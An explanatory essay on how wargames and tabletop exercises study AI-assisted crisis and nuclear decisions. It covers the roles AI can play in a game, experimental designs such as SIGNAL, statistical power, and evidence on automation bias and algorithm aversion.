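# Wargames as tests of AI-assisted crisis decisions, and the problem of stereotyped role-play

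## Wargames, tabletop exercises and the four roles AI can have in them

A wargame is a structured exercise in which players make decisions in a simulated conflict or crisis and then face consequences determined by the other players' moves and a referee's rulings. Armed forces have used wargames for two centuries to train officers and try out plans. Since the 1950s, governments and researchers have also used them to study political crises, including nuclear ones, for which there are few or no historical cases.

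Artificial intelligence (AI) can have four roles in these games. Some games are about AI. Others give the players an AI adviser, or use a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text and writes text in reply to instructions) as a player or the referee. These are different experiments, but news coverage tends to conflate them.

### One turn of a game

Suppose two invented countries, Maren and Tolvia, both claim a strait. Four people in one room play Maren's government: a prime minister, a foreign minister, a defence minister and a chief of the navy. They are Blue, the players' own side. Four people in a second room play Tolvia, and they are Red, the adversary. The group that runs the game, called control or the white cell, sits in a third room.

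Control opens the turn by giving both rooms the scenario, the background story from which play starts. Tolvia's coastguard has boarded a tanker flying Maren's flag, and a Maren frigate is six hours away. Twenty minutes later, control hands Blue a satellite photograph of Tolvia's naval base, with two submarines missing from their berths. The photograph is an inject, which is news or an event that control feeds into a game to pressure the players or force a particular decision. Red does not learn that Blue has the photograph.

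Each room argues and then writes down its move. Blue sends the frigate to escort the next tanker, orders the captain not to fire first, and offers Tolvia private talks. Red announces a naval exercise across the strait and tells a submarine to follow the frigate unseen. Control then adjudicates, which means deciding what each move achieves. The referee gives the frigate a one-in-three chance of detecting the submarine, rolls a die, and finds that it does. No rule covers when the offer of talks arrives, so the referee judges that it arrives two hours after the exercise begins. Control then tells each room only what its side would know. Blue starts the second turn knowing that an unidentified submarine is behind the frigate, while Red thinks the submarine is still hidden and takes the late offer for a reaction to its exercise.

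The confrontation with a submarine resulted from two moves, a die roll and the referee's ruling, though neither team chose it. Another referee might have given the players a much calmer second turn.

The same crisis could be run as a tabletop exercise, a discussion-based game in which participants in assigned roles respond to a scenario, often with little or no opposing play. Eight officials would sit round a table, a facilitator would read out the news about the tanker, and each official would explain what their ministry would do. Nobody would play Tolvia, and the facilitator might continue with the script whatever the officials answered. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) requires players' decisions in a wargame to change the course of events, and it excludes structured discussions with no adversary and no consequences. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of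 AI Race Dynamics* (2024), a paper on games about competition to develop AI, by contrast counts tabletop exercises as a form of wargaming that can have its own adjudication. Because definitions differ, the label is less informative than whether anyone played against the participants and whether the participants' choices affected what came next.

### What a game is for, and who plays the other side

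Some games exist to train people, so what matters is what the players learn. The U.S. Naval War College's *War Gamers' Handbook* describes one that the college's staff run regularly for the Senior Enlisted Academy to teach strategic planning with all the instruments of national power.

An exploratory game examines a problem that nobody yet understands well. In 2009 the college ran one on alternative command structures for a naval task force. The players identified strengths and weaknesses in each structure, and the Pacific Fleet's commander received the results. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) classifies many recent games about a Taiwan Strait crisis as exploratory. Organisers usually run such a game only once or twice, so its value lies mostly in how and why the players made their decisions, which makes the discussion afterwards very important.

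Testing a hypothesis takes more plays and a stricter design. In an experimental wargame, researchers run the same game many times and vary one feature at random to estimate its effect. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, writing in War on the Rocks, describes games from 2017 in which he randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Every team took the role of the same planning cell at a US air operations centre and had to respond to the downing of an aircraft.

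One event can serve more than one of these purposes, but usually not equally well. Francis McHugh, a gamer at the Naval War College, advised designers in 1966 to aim either at giving commanders experience or at giving them information. According to Rosenberg's *Being “Red”*, the opening of a new research centre at the college in 1981 encouraged a shift in emphasis there from training towards analysing and developing strategy.

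A game's purpose affects who plays the adversary. Lin-Greenberg's games were one-sided, meaning that the teams responded to a script rather than to an opposing team. In a two-sided game, such as the one about Maren and Tolvia, separate teams play against each other. In a 1.5-sided game, the designers fix the adversary's moves in advance, but the players believe they face a live opponent. The Naval War College uses "1.5-sided" differently, for a game in which the control team plays the opposition and invents its injects during play. Under that definition, a fully scripted game is single-sided, whatever the players believe.

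A script makes plays of a wargame comparable, since every team faces the same provocation, but it limits how much players' choices can affect the game. *Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the International Crisis War Game, a study of how cyberattacks on nuclear command systems affect the probability of nuclear war. Teams play a national security cabinet for three hours against an adversary whose behaviour the researchers have written beforehand. What a team does in the first round does not change the scenario in the second, so players never face the consequences of their choices. In Island Intercept, a two-sided game that begins with a crisis over Taiwan, teams playing the United States and China use cyber capabilities against each other, and an umpire settles the results with dice. Players face consequences in this game, but no two plays follow the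 same course, so a difference between two groups of players is harder to trace to a single cause.

Another argument for a live opponent is that a designer who writes Red's moves in advance can include only the moves they thought of. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to them.

### From Kriegsspiel to Proud Prophet

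Professional wargaming began in Prussia. In 1824 Georg von Reisswitz, an army officer, showed the General Staff a game that he and his father had developed, called Kriegsspiel, the German for wargame. Blue blocks stood for Prussian units and red blocks for the enemy, and wargames still use those colours. The players gave written orders to an umpire, who moved the blocks across accurate maps, rolled dice for combat and showed only those units that both sides could see. The calculations were slow, and in 1876 another officer, Julius von Verdy du Vernois, proposed dropping the rules and trusting the umpire's experience. Wargamers still argue about that choice. Other armies also took up wargaming. In a British game of 1905 about a war between Germany and France, the umpires found that shipping the army across the Channel took 34 days, when the Admiralty had expected seven.

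After the Second World War, wargame players began to take the roles of heads of government. In the mid-1950s, the social scientists Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier developed a political game at RAND, a research institute in California with close ties to the US Air Force. Teams played national governments and described their moves in words, referees ruled on whether each move was plausible, and events outside any government's control could upset everyone's plans. John Emery studied RAND's games of that decade in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021). *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a paper on language models in military decisions, credits Emery with the unproven hypothesis that highly abstract, computer-assisted games are more likely to end in escalation, including nuclear use, because they hide the ethical and other non-material harms of fighting. In a 2024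 lecture for ISODARCO, a school on disarmament, Andrew Reddie listed the choice between digital and analog games among the open questions about design.

Proud Prophet, which the US government played in 1983, is probably the best-known political-military game of the Cold War. It ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, writes that the ending shocked the participants and helped move US policy away from the idea that governments could control nuclear escalation. That influence came from the participants' experience of the game, and a single play cannot show how probable its ending was.

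Machine players date from the same period. In May 1983, Steeb and Gillogly's *Design for an Advanced Red Agent for the Rand Strategy Assessment Center* set out technical options for a program that would play the Soviet Union in automated wargames. According to *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024), earlier efforts at automation largely left aside games in which players may propose anything they like in their own words. Goldhamer and Speier's game was of this kind, and language models can now take part in such games.

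### Four roles for AI

AI can be a capability or a danger inside the scenario. People make all the decisions, and the AI they face is imagined by the designers. Examples include the games in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* and a tabletop exercise by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, on the risks of bringing AI into nuclear command systems. A frightening outcome in such a game is evidence about the participants' expectations and plans, but not about how an actual AI system behaves, because the game didn't include one.

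As an adviser, AI provides warnings, assessments, forecasts or recommended actions, but people make the decisions. Researchers can give this advice to only some teams and then compare what the teams do.

AI can also take a player's seat. In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University had an off-the-shelf AI system run a Russian Red team against defence attachés from NATO countries in a hypothetical Arctic crisis. According to the institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), the purpose was to find out whether such a system could credibly simulate a state's behaviour, not to assess the attachés' decisions. In an AI-only game, language models make all the players' decisions. Many wargamers would refuse to call that a wargame. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* requires human players and classes anything with automated decisions as computer-assisted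 analysis. Panda and Reddie, who both study nuclear crises with wargames, call AI-only wargaming a category error because a wargame is a method for studying human judgement. Whatever the exercise is called, they seem right that models playing each other produce data about models rather than about human judgement.

The remaining role is referee, in which software decides what the moves achieve or helps a human decide. Panda and Reddie are more hopeful about using software for this, for drafting injects and for checking a scenario for contradictions before play.

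One system can fill several roles. Snow Globe, a platform from In-Q-Tel's research team, can advise players, play allies or adversaries, write injects and evaluate outcomes. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that In-Q-Tel and the CIA held in April 2025, in which six people worked out a response to a geopolitical crisis with AI assistants. Three-quarters of those who answered the survey afterwards said their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. This result comes from a very small group and concerns only the adviser role, so it doesn't show how well Snow Globe would play an adversary.

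| AI's role | Who makes the players' decisions | What the game can be evidence about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Part of the scenario | People | How people expect to handle a capability or danger that the designers imagined |
| Adviser | People, with advice from software | How people use or ignore that advice under the game's conditions |
| Player in a game with people | People and a model | How the model plays its part, and how people respond to it |
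| Player in an AI-only game | Models | How those models behave with that scenario and those instructions |
| Referee | People, models or both | How rulings, and the outcomes that follow from them, depend on the software |

The usual mistake in press reports is to confuse one role in the table with another. When Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three leading models play out nuclear crises against each other, headlines called the models bloodthirsty, and some commentators concluded that AI in military decision systems would necessarily create new paths to escalation. The models in his study were players with nobody above them, whereas a sceptical official can reject an adviser's recommendation. Testing an AI adviser therefore requires people in the game.

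### Where militaries use AI now

Militaries already use decision-support systems in war. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) states that US Central Command reportedly relied heavily on the Maven Smart System in the war against Iran. Maven combines sensor data and helps identify targets, and it brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Before 2026, twenty people in an American corps had used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than two thousand during the invasion of Iraq. Ukraine gathers battlefield data and gets recommendations from systems such as Delta and Kropyva.

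Israel has used the Gospel and Lavender systems in Gaza, and accounts of the human role in targeting decisions conflict. Rautenbach cites six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who said that checking a target from Lavender could take as little as 20 seconds, but adds that their testimony remains largely unverified. Kahn and colleagues think that the early reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence human commanders had chosen to accept.

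Most military decision-support systems are still in development, according to Kahn and colleagues. The fielded examples here mainly help forces already in combat find targets and follow the battle. Advising a cabinet on whether to fight at all, as in many crisis games, is a different task.

Wargaming itself has changed more slowly. The Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Wargaming Needs AI. The Department of War Isn’t Ready* reports that the US Department of War still depends overwhelmingly on physical maps, fixed scenarios and slow manual play. Its classified games mostly run without digital tools, and the services keep their records in separate systems, so there is little shared data for training models or comparing games.

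## What kinds of conclusion a game can support

Suppose the first turn of the imaginary crisis between Maren and Tolvia ends as described, with a submarine trailing Maren's frigate. The organisers could draw four kinds of conclusion from it, each needing more evidence than the one before.

| Kind of claim | Example | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possibility: something could happen | A dispute over a tanker can lead to a confrontation with a submarine that neither government chose | One play, in which plausible moves and rulings led to the event |
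| Reasons: why players chose as they did | Maren's ministers sent the frigate because they expected another boarding | One play, with a record of what the players knew and said when they decided |
| Cause: one feature made a difference | An AI adviser makes teams more likely to send the frigate | Many plays, with the adviser given to teams at random |
| Forecast: events will go this way | A real government in Maren's position will send its frigate | A record of successful predictions made by the same method |

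A game can refute a planner who says that an event cannot happen, but only if the players' own decisions led to it. If the control team scripts a submarine's appearance, for example, the game shows only that the team thought of it. A game can also show why players made a decision, but this finding holds only for the people who played. Another cabinet might make the same decision, such as sending a frigate, for a different reason.

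### What one-off exercises produce

On 10 April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology brought more than 60 officials, technical experts and civil society figures to Washington to discuss AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of an attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. The institute's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* describes the four imagined worlds they worked through. In the first, AI is deeply embedded in NC3 under agreed international rules. In the second, states race to install it with no shared standards. In the third, states keep AI out of critical functions. In the fourth, the United States and China hold back while Russia, Pakistan and North Korea do not.

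The groups had 18 questions to discuss, including which eight to ten decisions or events would have to happen by 2030 for their world to come about, and what the risks of false alarms were. The organisers urged participants not to "fight the scenario". There was no opposing team, and no group's answer changed what came next.

An exercise like this produces possible ways each world could come about, along with the judgement of people who know the systems. The institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, reported in *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025) that military procurement could not keep up with innovation and that NC3 operators distrusted powerful new tools. By December, the institute's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025) had listed three takeaways: that strategic stability depends on human control, transparency and shared definitions; that no existing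 framework credibly covers the certification of AI in military systems; and that researchers need purpose-built wargames to test decision-support tools under pressure.

The takeaway about stability is the weakest of these findings. Participants had agreed to accept the arms-race scenario's premise that AI without shared norms shortened decision times and raised the risk of a pre-emptive strike, so the game could not test that premise. Rautenbach thinks the exercise produced meaningful insights but notes that it was not an experimental wargame.

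RAND Europe's exercises gave participants more to decide. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions, in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model backed by the government, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, so anybody could download and run it. The government could put pressure on FlowGPT's developer but had no such leverage over the new model.

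These sessions are good evidence of why officials acted as they did. Officials spent time debating what they were facing because they had no agreed threshold for calling it a national crisis. They could not judge the danger with confidence because they depended on the developer's account of the risks. Acting against the developer also meant admitting that the state had funded a problem. Participants therefore wanted agreed thresholds and independent technical expertise, which seems sensible.

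The exercises could not test the causal claim that thresholds would have made the cabinets respond faster, because no cabinet had thresholds to use. Comparing the three countries was not an experiment either, since a difference between the Dutch and French sessions might come from the country or from which 15 people were in the room. The open-weight model also always came second, after the officials had spent a turn on the crisis, so any change in their discussion could be due to practice.

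Repeating an exercise doesn't solve this by itself. CSIS's *Tabletop Exercise Takeaways* describes an exercise on surveillance and warning technologies in nuclear crises, which the Washington think tank ran eight times with nearly 150 people. One scenario was an early crisis with China, and the other was a crisis with North Korea in which fighting had already begun. If participants took more risks in one of them, the cause could be the adversary or the stage of the crisis. CSIS states that it did not design the exercises to produce replicable, quantifiable results.

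### SIGNAL: a wargame built as an experiment

To show that one feature caused a difference, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. They can't replay the same crisis with the same people, who would remember the first run. An experimental wargame instead lets them compare groups with and without the feature, because random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else.

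The Strategic Interaction Game between Nuclear Armed Lands (SIGNAL) does this for a question about "tailored" nuclear weapons, which have a low explosive yield or produce a special effect, such as an electromagnetic pulse that disables equipment. Some strategists think these weapons strengthen deterrence because a threat to use them is easier to believe, while others think they make leaders more tempted to start using nuclear weapons.

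Three people play SIGNAL online for five rounds as Green, Purple and Orange. In each round they place tokens on a map of hexagons to mark where they might act, and lay cards face down. The back of a card shows whether it is nuclear, conventional or for building, but not the exact action, so players can threaten and bluff. They then take turns to act, and the program updates their resources and scores. Players score by building infrastructure, gaining resources and keeping their home territory. Only Green and Purple have nuclear weapons. In the control games these are all high-yield, and each destroys six hexagons. In the treatment games they also have a low-yield weapon that destroys one hexagon and a pulse weapon that disables the infrastructure on one.

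According to *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022), early tests showed that even a superficial resemblance to a real country changed how people played, so the designers made the game look abstract, with no familiar coastlines and no red country. Fixed rules replace the referee, which lets the researchers run hundreds of identical games. The fixed rules also remove the danger that a control team might steer a game towards the result its sponsor wants, which SIGNAL researchers Andrew Reddie and Bethany Goldblum raise in Lawfare.

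SIGNAL's rules attach no special penalty to nuclear use, because a penalty could bias the behaviour under study. But without one, players give up about as much for a nuclear strike as for other military action, so how often they use nuclear weapons depends partly on this design choice.

In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) analysed 425 games, 209 without tailored weapons and 216 with them. Their estimates imply that players used nuclear weapons in about 73% of games in both groups. Players knew that the game would end after the fifth round, so nobody could retaliate for an attack made in it. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis without that round. The rates were then about 61% without tailored weapons and 66% with them, a gap that chance could easily produce.

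The researchers also surveyed 208 people on the same question. Respondents advised a national leader through a crisis that began with an adversary's plan for a nearby military base, continued with an unattributed cyberattack and ended with a nuclear threat. In the survey, the available weapons made a large difference. About 33% of respondents recommended nuclear use when they had only high-yield weapons, compared with 64% when they also had tailored ones. The share roughly doubled. Reddie and Goldblum describe the second group as about three times as likely to use nuclear weapons, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

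The gap between the survey's effect and the game's is too large to be due to chance, but its cause is harder to identify because the survey had different participants, no live opponents and no consequences. The survey also let people recommend as many actions as they liked and gave those with tailored weapons three nuclear options instead of one, which probably accounts for some of the difference. When the researchers counted only respondents who ranked a nuclear option first, the rates fell to about 9% and 15%, and the difference between them was no longer statistically significant.

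Survey respondents with tailored weapons were also less likely to recommend high-yield ones (about 20%, compared with 33% of those without), which suggests that they used the tailored weapons instead. Reddie and Goldblum also find support for substitution in the game, but that estimate is small and compatible with no effect.

Random assignment supports causal conclusions only about the factor that researchers randomised. In SIGNAL, women's odds of being the first to use nuclear weapons were about 28% lower than men's. Sex was not randomly assigned, so this is an association that other differences between the men and women who signed up could explain.

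### Why a team counts once

SIGNAL's players decide alone, but governments usually decide in groups, so many crisis games use teams. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on the International Crisis War Game, in which 580 people played in 115 teams of four to six. Because each team acted as a cabinet and wrote one response plan together, the experiment has 115 observations of what cabinets decided.

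Members of a team heard the same arguments, and one persuasive defence minister may have won over the other four, so counting 580 separate decisions would overstate the evidence. If N people play in teams of m, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between answers within a team, a standard formula treats the data as equivalent to answers from about N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent people. A joint plan is the same for every member, so ρ is 1 and 580 people in teams of five count as 116. Members can disagree in a private survey after the game. If ρ were 0.3 in that survey, they would count as about 264.

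The same error can occur when players are on opposite sides. Green's decision to use a nuclear weapon affects what Purple does next, so their decisions are not independent. When Reddie and Goldblum analysed nuclear use by player instead of by game, they had 850 observations instead of 425. The estimated effect stayed the same, but its standard error (the typical size of chance variation in the estimate) fell from 0.218 to 0.154. This is a fall by a factor of √2, the same as if every game had been entered twice. The smaller standard error did no harm here because the effect was close to zero, but with a larger effect it could have made a chance result look significant.

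### How large a difference a small game can detect

Suppose researchers give half the teams an AI adviser and compare how often each group uses force. With n teams in each group and a true rate near one half, the variance of each group's observed rate is 0.25/n. The difference between the two rates has a variance equal to their sum, 0.5/n, so its standard error is √(0.5/n).

In the usual 5% test, a difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, the observed difference would fall below the threshold about half the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result (80% power), the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or about 2.8 in total. The smallest difference the experiment can reliably detect is therefore about 2.8 × √(0.5/n).

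| Independent observations, split into two equal arms | Smallest reliably detectable difference |
| --- | --- |
| 29 individual players | 52 percentage points |
| 48 teams | 40 percentage points |
| 115 teams | 26 percentage points |
| 425 games | 14 percentage points |

For the seven teams in Lin-Greenberg's 2017 games, the formula gives an impossible result of more than 100 percentage points. The approximation is poor for so few teams. Researchers can learn a lot about reasoning from seven teams, but the sample is still too small to show them much about rates.

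These are large differences. An adviser that raised the use of force from 40% to 60% would matter a great deal to a government, yet an experiment with 48 teams would have only about a 30% chance of finding a significant effect. A null result from a game of that size is therefore weak evidence that the adviser has no effect. The range of effects consistent with the data is more useful to readers. SIGNAL's range is fairly narrow, at roughly nine points either side of zero, so its null result is informative.

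Significant results from small games can also exaggerate the true effect. With 48 teams, the observed difference has to reach about 28 points to be significant, so if the true effect is 20 points, every significant result will be too large.

The International Crisis War Game produced both a weak result and a stronger one. Some teams had a cyber exploit, a secret way into the adversary's nuclear command network. In the milder of the game's two scenarios, 38% and 41% of teams in the two groups with an exploit put their nuclear forces on alert, compared with 28% in the two groups without one. This gap of about 12 points is much too small to detect reliably with 115 teams, though Schneider and colleagues treat it as an effect of the exploit. In the harsher scenario, 21% and 11% of teams in the groups with an exploit used nuclear weapons, and no team without one did. Chance is a less likely explanation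 for this difference, because rates near zero vary less than rates near one half.

Halving the detectable difference takes four times as many plays. To detect a difference of 10 points reliably, researchers would need about 392 teams in each arm, or more than 3,900 players in teams of five.

### From an effect to a forecast

Even a precise estimate of an effect in a game is not a forecast. Players used nuclear weapons in nearly three-quarters of SIGNAL games. In the International Crisis War Game, they never used them in the milder scenario and used them in 9% of games in the harsher one. The two games had different rules, goals and scenarios, and nothing in either shows which figure is closest to the probability of nuclear use in a real crisis.

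Before a game could be trusted as a forecasting method, its organisers would have to publish probabilities ahead of many real events and check whether those they called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. Nuclear crises are too rare for that. Reddie and Goldblum acknowledge that they would ideally have checked SIGNAL against real cases, and used the survey because so few exist. But even perfect agreement between a game and a survey would not show that either matched how governments behave.

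Lin-Greenberg, Reid Pauly and Jacquelyn Schneider recommend using wargames to explain outcomes rather than predict them. Tecott (2022) replies in *Article Review 157* that this caution can go too far, because a theory about what causes behaviour also implies predictions, at least probabilistic ones, and a well-designed game played many times should change what researchers expect.

If AI advice made teams in a good experiment much readier to use force, that would be a reason to expect some increase elsewhere. The experiment would not show how ready real cabinets were to use force without such advice, and a different scenario might change the size of the increase or even turn it into a decrease.

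War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* is blunter, saying that anyone whose answer is a number should use another method. That is good advice for measuring a missile's performance, but experimental wargames do produce useful numbers in the form of differences between groups of players.

### The case for games, and the objections

Researchers run games despite their many limits, even though surveys are far cheaper, partly because choices in a game can have consequences. A SIGNAL player who breaks an agreement faces the former partner again in the next round, whereas a survey respondent goes on to the next question.

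Players also respond to each other in ways that designers don't have to script. Reddie and Goldblum saw players ask for promises not to use nuclear weapons first, offer nuclear protection to others, and make and break alliances.

Games also leave a record of people's reasoning. According to one common theory, a government afraid of losing control of its nuclear weapons will be tempted to use them early. Some teams in the International Crisis War Game learned that the adversary could cut off their nuclear forces with a cyberattack, and many of their players said this made them hold back. Several doubted that their weapons would work. Counting nuclear strikes alone would not have revealed these reasons. But players gave these explanations after deciding, and people do not always know why they acted.

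Few games have all of these strengths, and the International Crisis War Game gives up the first two to keep its plays comparable.

Critics object that players come to a game wanting to act. According to a 2026 essay in *War on the Rocks*, games give players a strong bias towards action that real governments do not share. Michaels (2024), in *Politically unthinkable*, asks why nuclear weapons are used in scenarios when they have not been used in war since 1945, and whether scenarios leave out the political difficulty of ordering their use.

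The International Crisis War Game partly answers the concern about stereotyped role-play, because it shows that players can show restraint when a game gives them other options. In its harsher scenario, the adversary had invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike, yet 91% of games had no nuclear use and only 37% had a counter-invasion. A bias that affects both arms of an experiment equally also cancels out when researchers compare them. The comparison is less informative when the bias pushes the measured rates very high, because the feature under study then has little room to raise them further.

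The lack of real stakes is a harder objection to answer. Tecott points out that no design can make players face the destruction of cities and the deaths of millions, and that it is a leap to assume they would think the same way under such stress. Defenders appeal to immersion. Schneider and colleagues, for example, cite Thomas Schelling's recollection that participants came to see a game as real, or as something that could become real. But players absorbed in a game still do not fear for their families. The better reply is that surveys and mathematical models have no real stakes either, and that games at least add time pressure, colleagues and argument. Games are therefore preferable to these alternatives for some questions, but they are not a substitute for observing a real crisis.

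Small samples are a common practical problem. The same War on the Rocks essay reviewed self-described analytic wargames and reports that most had not adequately quantified statistical significance or run enough control games. SIGNAL got a large sample by recruiting online, partly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and by using a game that new players could learn quickly. Reddie and Goldblum found only negligible differences between games with more and fewer players who had national security experience or knowledge of nuclear issues. That is mildly reassuring about using amateurs, but few of these players had any experience of cabinet-level decisions, and people who do are hard to recruit in the hundreds.

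## How people in games use, ignore and delegate to machines

Suppose Maren's cabinet has an AI adviser, and its latest estimate puts Tolvia's missing submarine back in port. The ministers can accept the estimate and recall the frigate, or reject it and keep searching. Whether either choice is a mistake depends on how reliable the estimate is and what else the ministers know.

Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian,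 but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

### When following a machine is a mistake

Both definitions depend on what the machine's accuracy warrants. Suppose a naval officer must classify 100 sonar contacts as submarines or harmless. Working alone, the officer gets 70 right and the software gets 90 right, and their errors are unrelated.

| | Software right | Software wrong |
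| --- | --- | --- |
| Officer right | 63 | 7 |
| Officer wrong | 27 | 3 |

The officer and the software disagree on 34 contacts, and the software is right on 27 of them (79%). An officer who always defers to the software gets 90 contacts right instead of 70, but gives up a correct answer for a wrong one on seven contacts. Always deferring is still the better policy unless the officer can tell which seven those are, although anyone who looked only at those seven would diagnose automation bias.

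If the software instead gets only 60 right, it disagrees with the officer on 46 contacts and is right on 18 of them. An officer who always defers then drops from 70 right to 60, so the same behaviour as before is now a mistake. In general, if the software is right with probability q and the person with probability p, deferring is the better choice when q(1 − p) > p(1 − q), or simply q > p. This assumes that both kinds of error are equally harmful, which is rarely true in a crisis.

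High overall accuracy can also mislead when the event is rare. A warning system that detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1% of quiet days is 99% accurate. If an attack comes on one day in 10,000, though, the system will produce about 100 false alarms for every real one. An official therefore has good reason to doubt any single alarm, and doing so is not algorithm aversion.

To show automation bias, researchers need to know how accurate a machine's advice was and whether people could have checked it, as well as how often people took it. When machines are very accurate, people stop checking them. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which reports that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

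### Identifying aircraft in ten seconds

The most direct measurement of automation bias among future officers comes from a survey experiment rather than a game. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets used the wings and tail of aircraft in images to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They did five practice rounds, then ten timed rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to answer and some of the aircraft's features were partly or fully hidden. In each round, a cadet gave an answer, usually received advice, and could then keep or change the answer.

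The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, and whether the cadets were told that this source had been extensively tested or was still in testing. The advice was right in some rounds and wrong in others. For comparison, Kahn and colleagues used 702 people from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. All were 25 or younger and had attended university.

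The researchers measured automation bias using only the five easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right, so they understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8% or so of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for practice scores, trust in AI and several other differences.

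That is a large gap, and cadets do seem to have been harder to mislead, though the reason is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest military education and exposure to AI, but nobody assigned people to West Point at random, and the two surveys took place on either side of the release of ChatGPT. The members of the public were also poor at the task, getting 52% of the practice identifications right, hardly better than guessing, while the cadets got 77%. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice from almost any competent source. Adjusting for practice scores deals with some of this, though probably not all.

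Cadets also changed their answers more often when the source had been extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when it had not (4.6%). Whether the source was an AI or a human made almost no difference (6.5% and 6.1%). Someone with well-calibrated trust would behave in roughly this way. The young members of the public barely responded to either the level of testing or the type of source.

The result on algorithm aversion is much less secure. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that both groups were more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice. They write that they counted only cases in which the AI's advice contradicted the person's first answer, but their numbers don't fit that description. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and AI advice appeared in about 44% of rounds, so about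 519 easier rounds should have included it. The published count is 516, so it appears to include nearly all of those rounds, whether or not the AI disagreed with the cadet.

If so, a cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, learned that the AI agreed and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice. Given how well cadets did in practice, such cases could make up most of the 44%. The figure is therefore not good evidence that people reject nearly half of the correct advice they get from machines.

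The experiment also lacks most of what a game would add. The cadets had no opponent and no colleagues to argue with, a wrong identification had no consequences, and each round was over in seconds. Every aircraft also had a correct identification, whereas a cabinet deciding whether to recall a frigate has no known right answer to check its decision against. The study is good evidence about quick perceptual judgement, which is part of some military jobs, but weak evidence about advice on whether to fight.

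### Officials who wanted to see the test results

The Institute for Security and Technology ran an exercise on those larger decisions for the US State Department, separate from its 2025 event with four imagined worlds. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes how participants acted as national security advisers in a crisis among four fictional countries. They first considered whether to bring AI into nuclear command. Later rounds introduced systems that merged data streams, decision-support systems, attacks on those systems and, finally, AI for targeting.

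The exercise's best-known finding is that participants expressed more confidence in human sources of advice than in machines. Wehsener and colleagues don't report the size of the gap, and they suggest studying it further. The closest available measurement is from the aircraft survey, where the label "AI" or "human analyst" changed the cadets' behaviour by less than half a percentage point, slightly in the AI's favour. The tasks are too different for this to refute the exercise's finding, but it does show that people don't inevitably distrust machines in general.

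It is also unclear whether the participants were showing algorithm aversion. They complained that they had no comprehensive accuracy statistics and no clear account of how the military had tested the systems, and they worried that an adversary might have corrupted the data. Refusing to rely on a system in a nuclear crisis may be justified when there is no evidence that it is accurate.

Some participants argued that decision-makers have learned through training how much to doubt human intelligence reports but have no similar sense of how much to doubt an algorithm. Several others cautioned that people may overestimate how accurate human intelligence is. Both points can be true, since knowing a source's weaknesses helps only if people allow for them.

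Participants' distrust depended on what the tool did. CasX, designed to limit casualties, caused little concern. DialY, which analysed the risk of escalation, was far more controversial, and some participants thought it might be better suited to tactical, non-nuclear operations. One plausible reason is that people can picture what a casualty estimate measures and how to check it, while there have been very few nuclear crises against which to test an estimate of escalation risk.

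Many participants were still willing to leave the systems on during the crisis to learn how accurate they were. Some would test them this way but not use them. That would be difficult, because an official who has seen an estimate can't easily ignore it. A single crisis is also a poor test of accuracy.

A technical expert in the exercise drew a more useful distinction, between officials who treat an algorithm's output as an idea that somebody must still verify and officials who treat it as already verified. The same software is much more dangerous in the second case.

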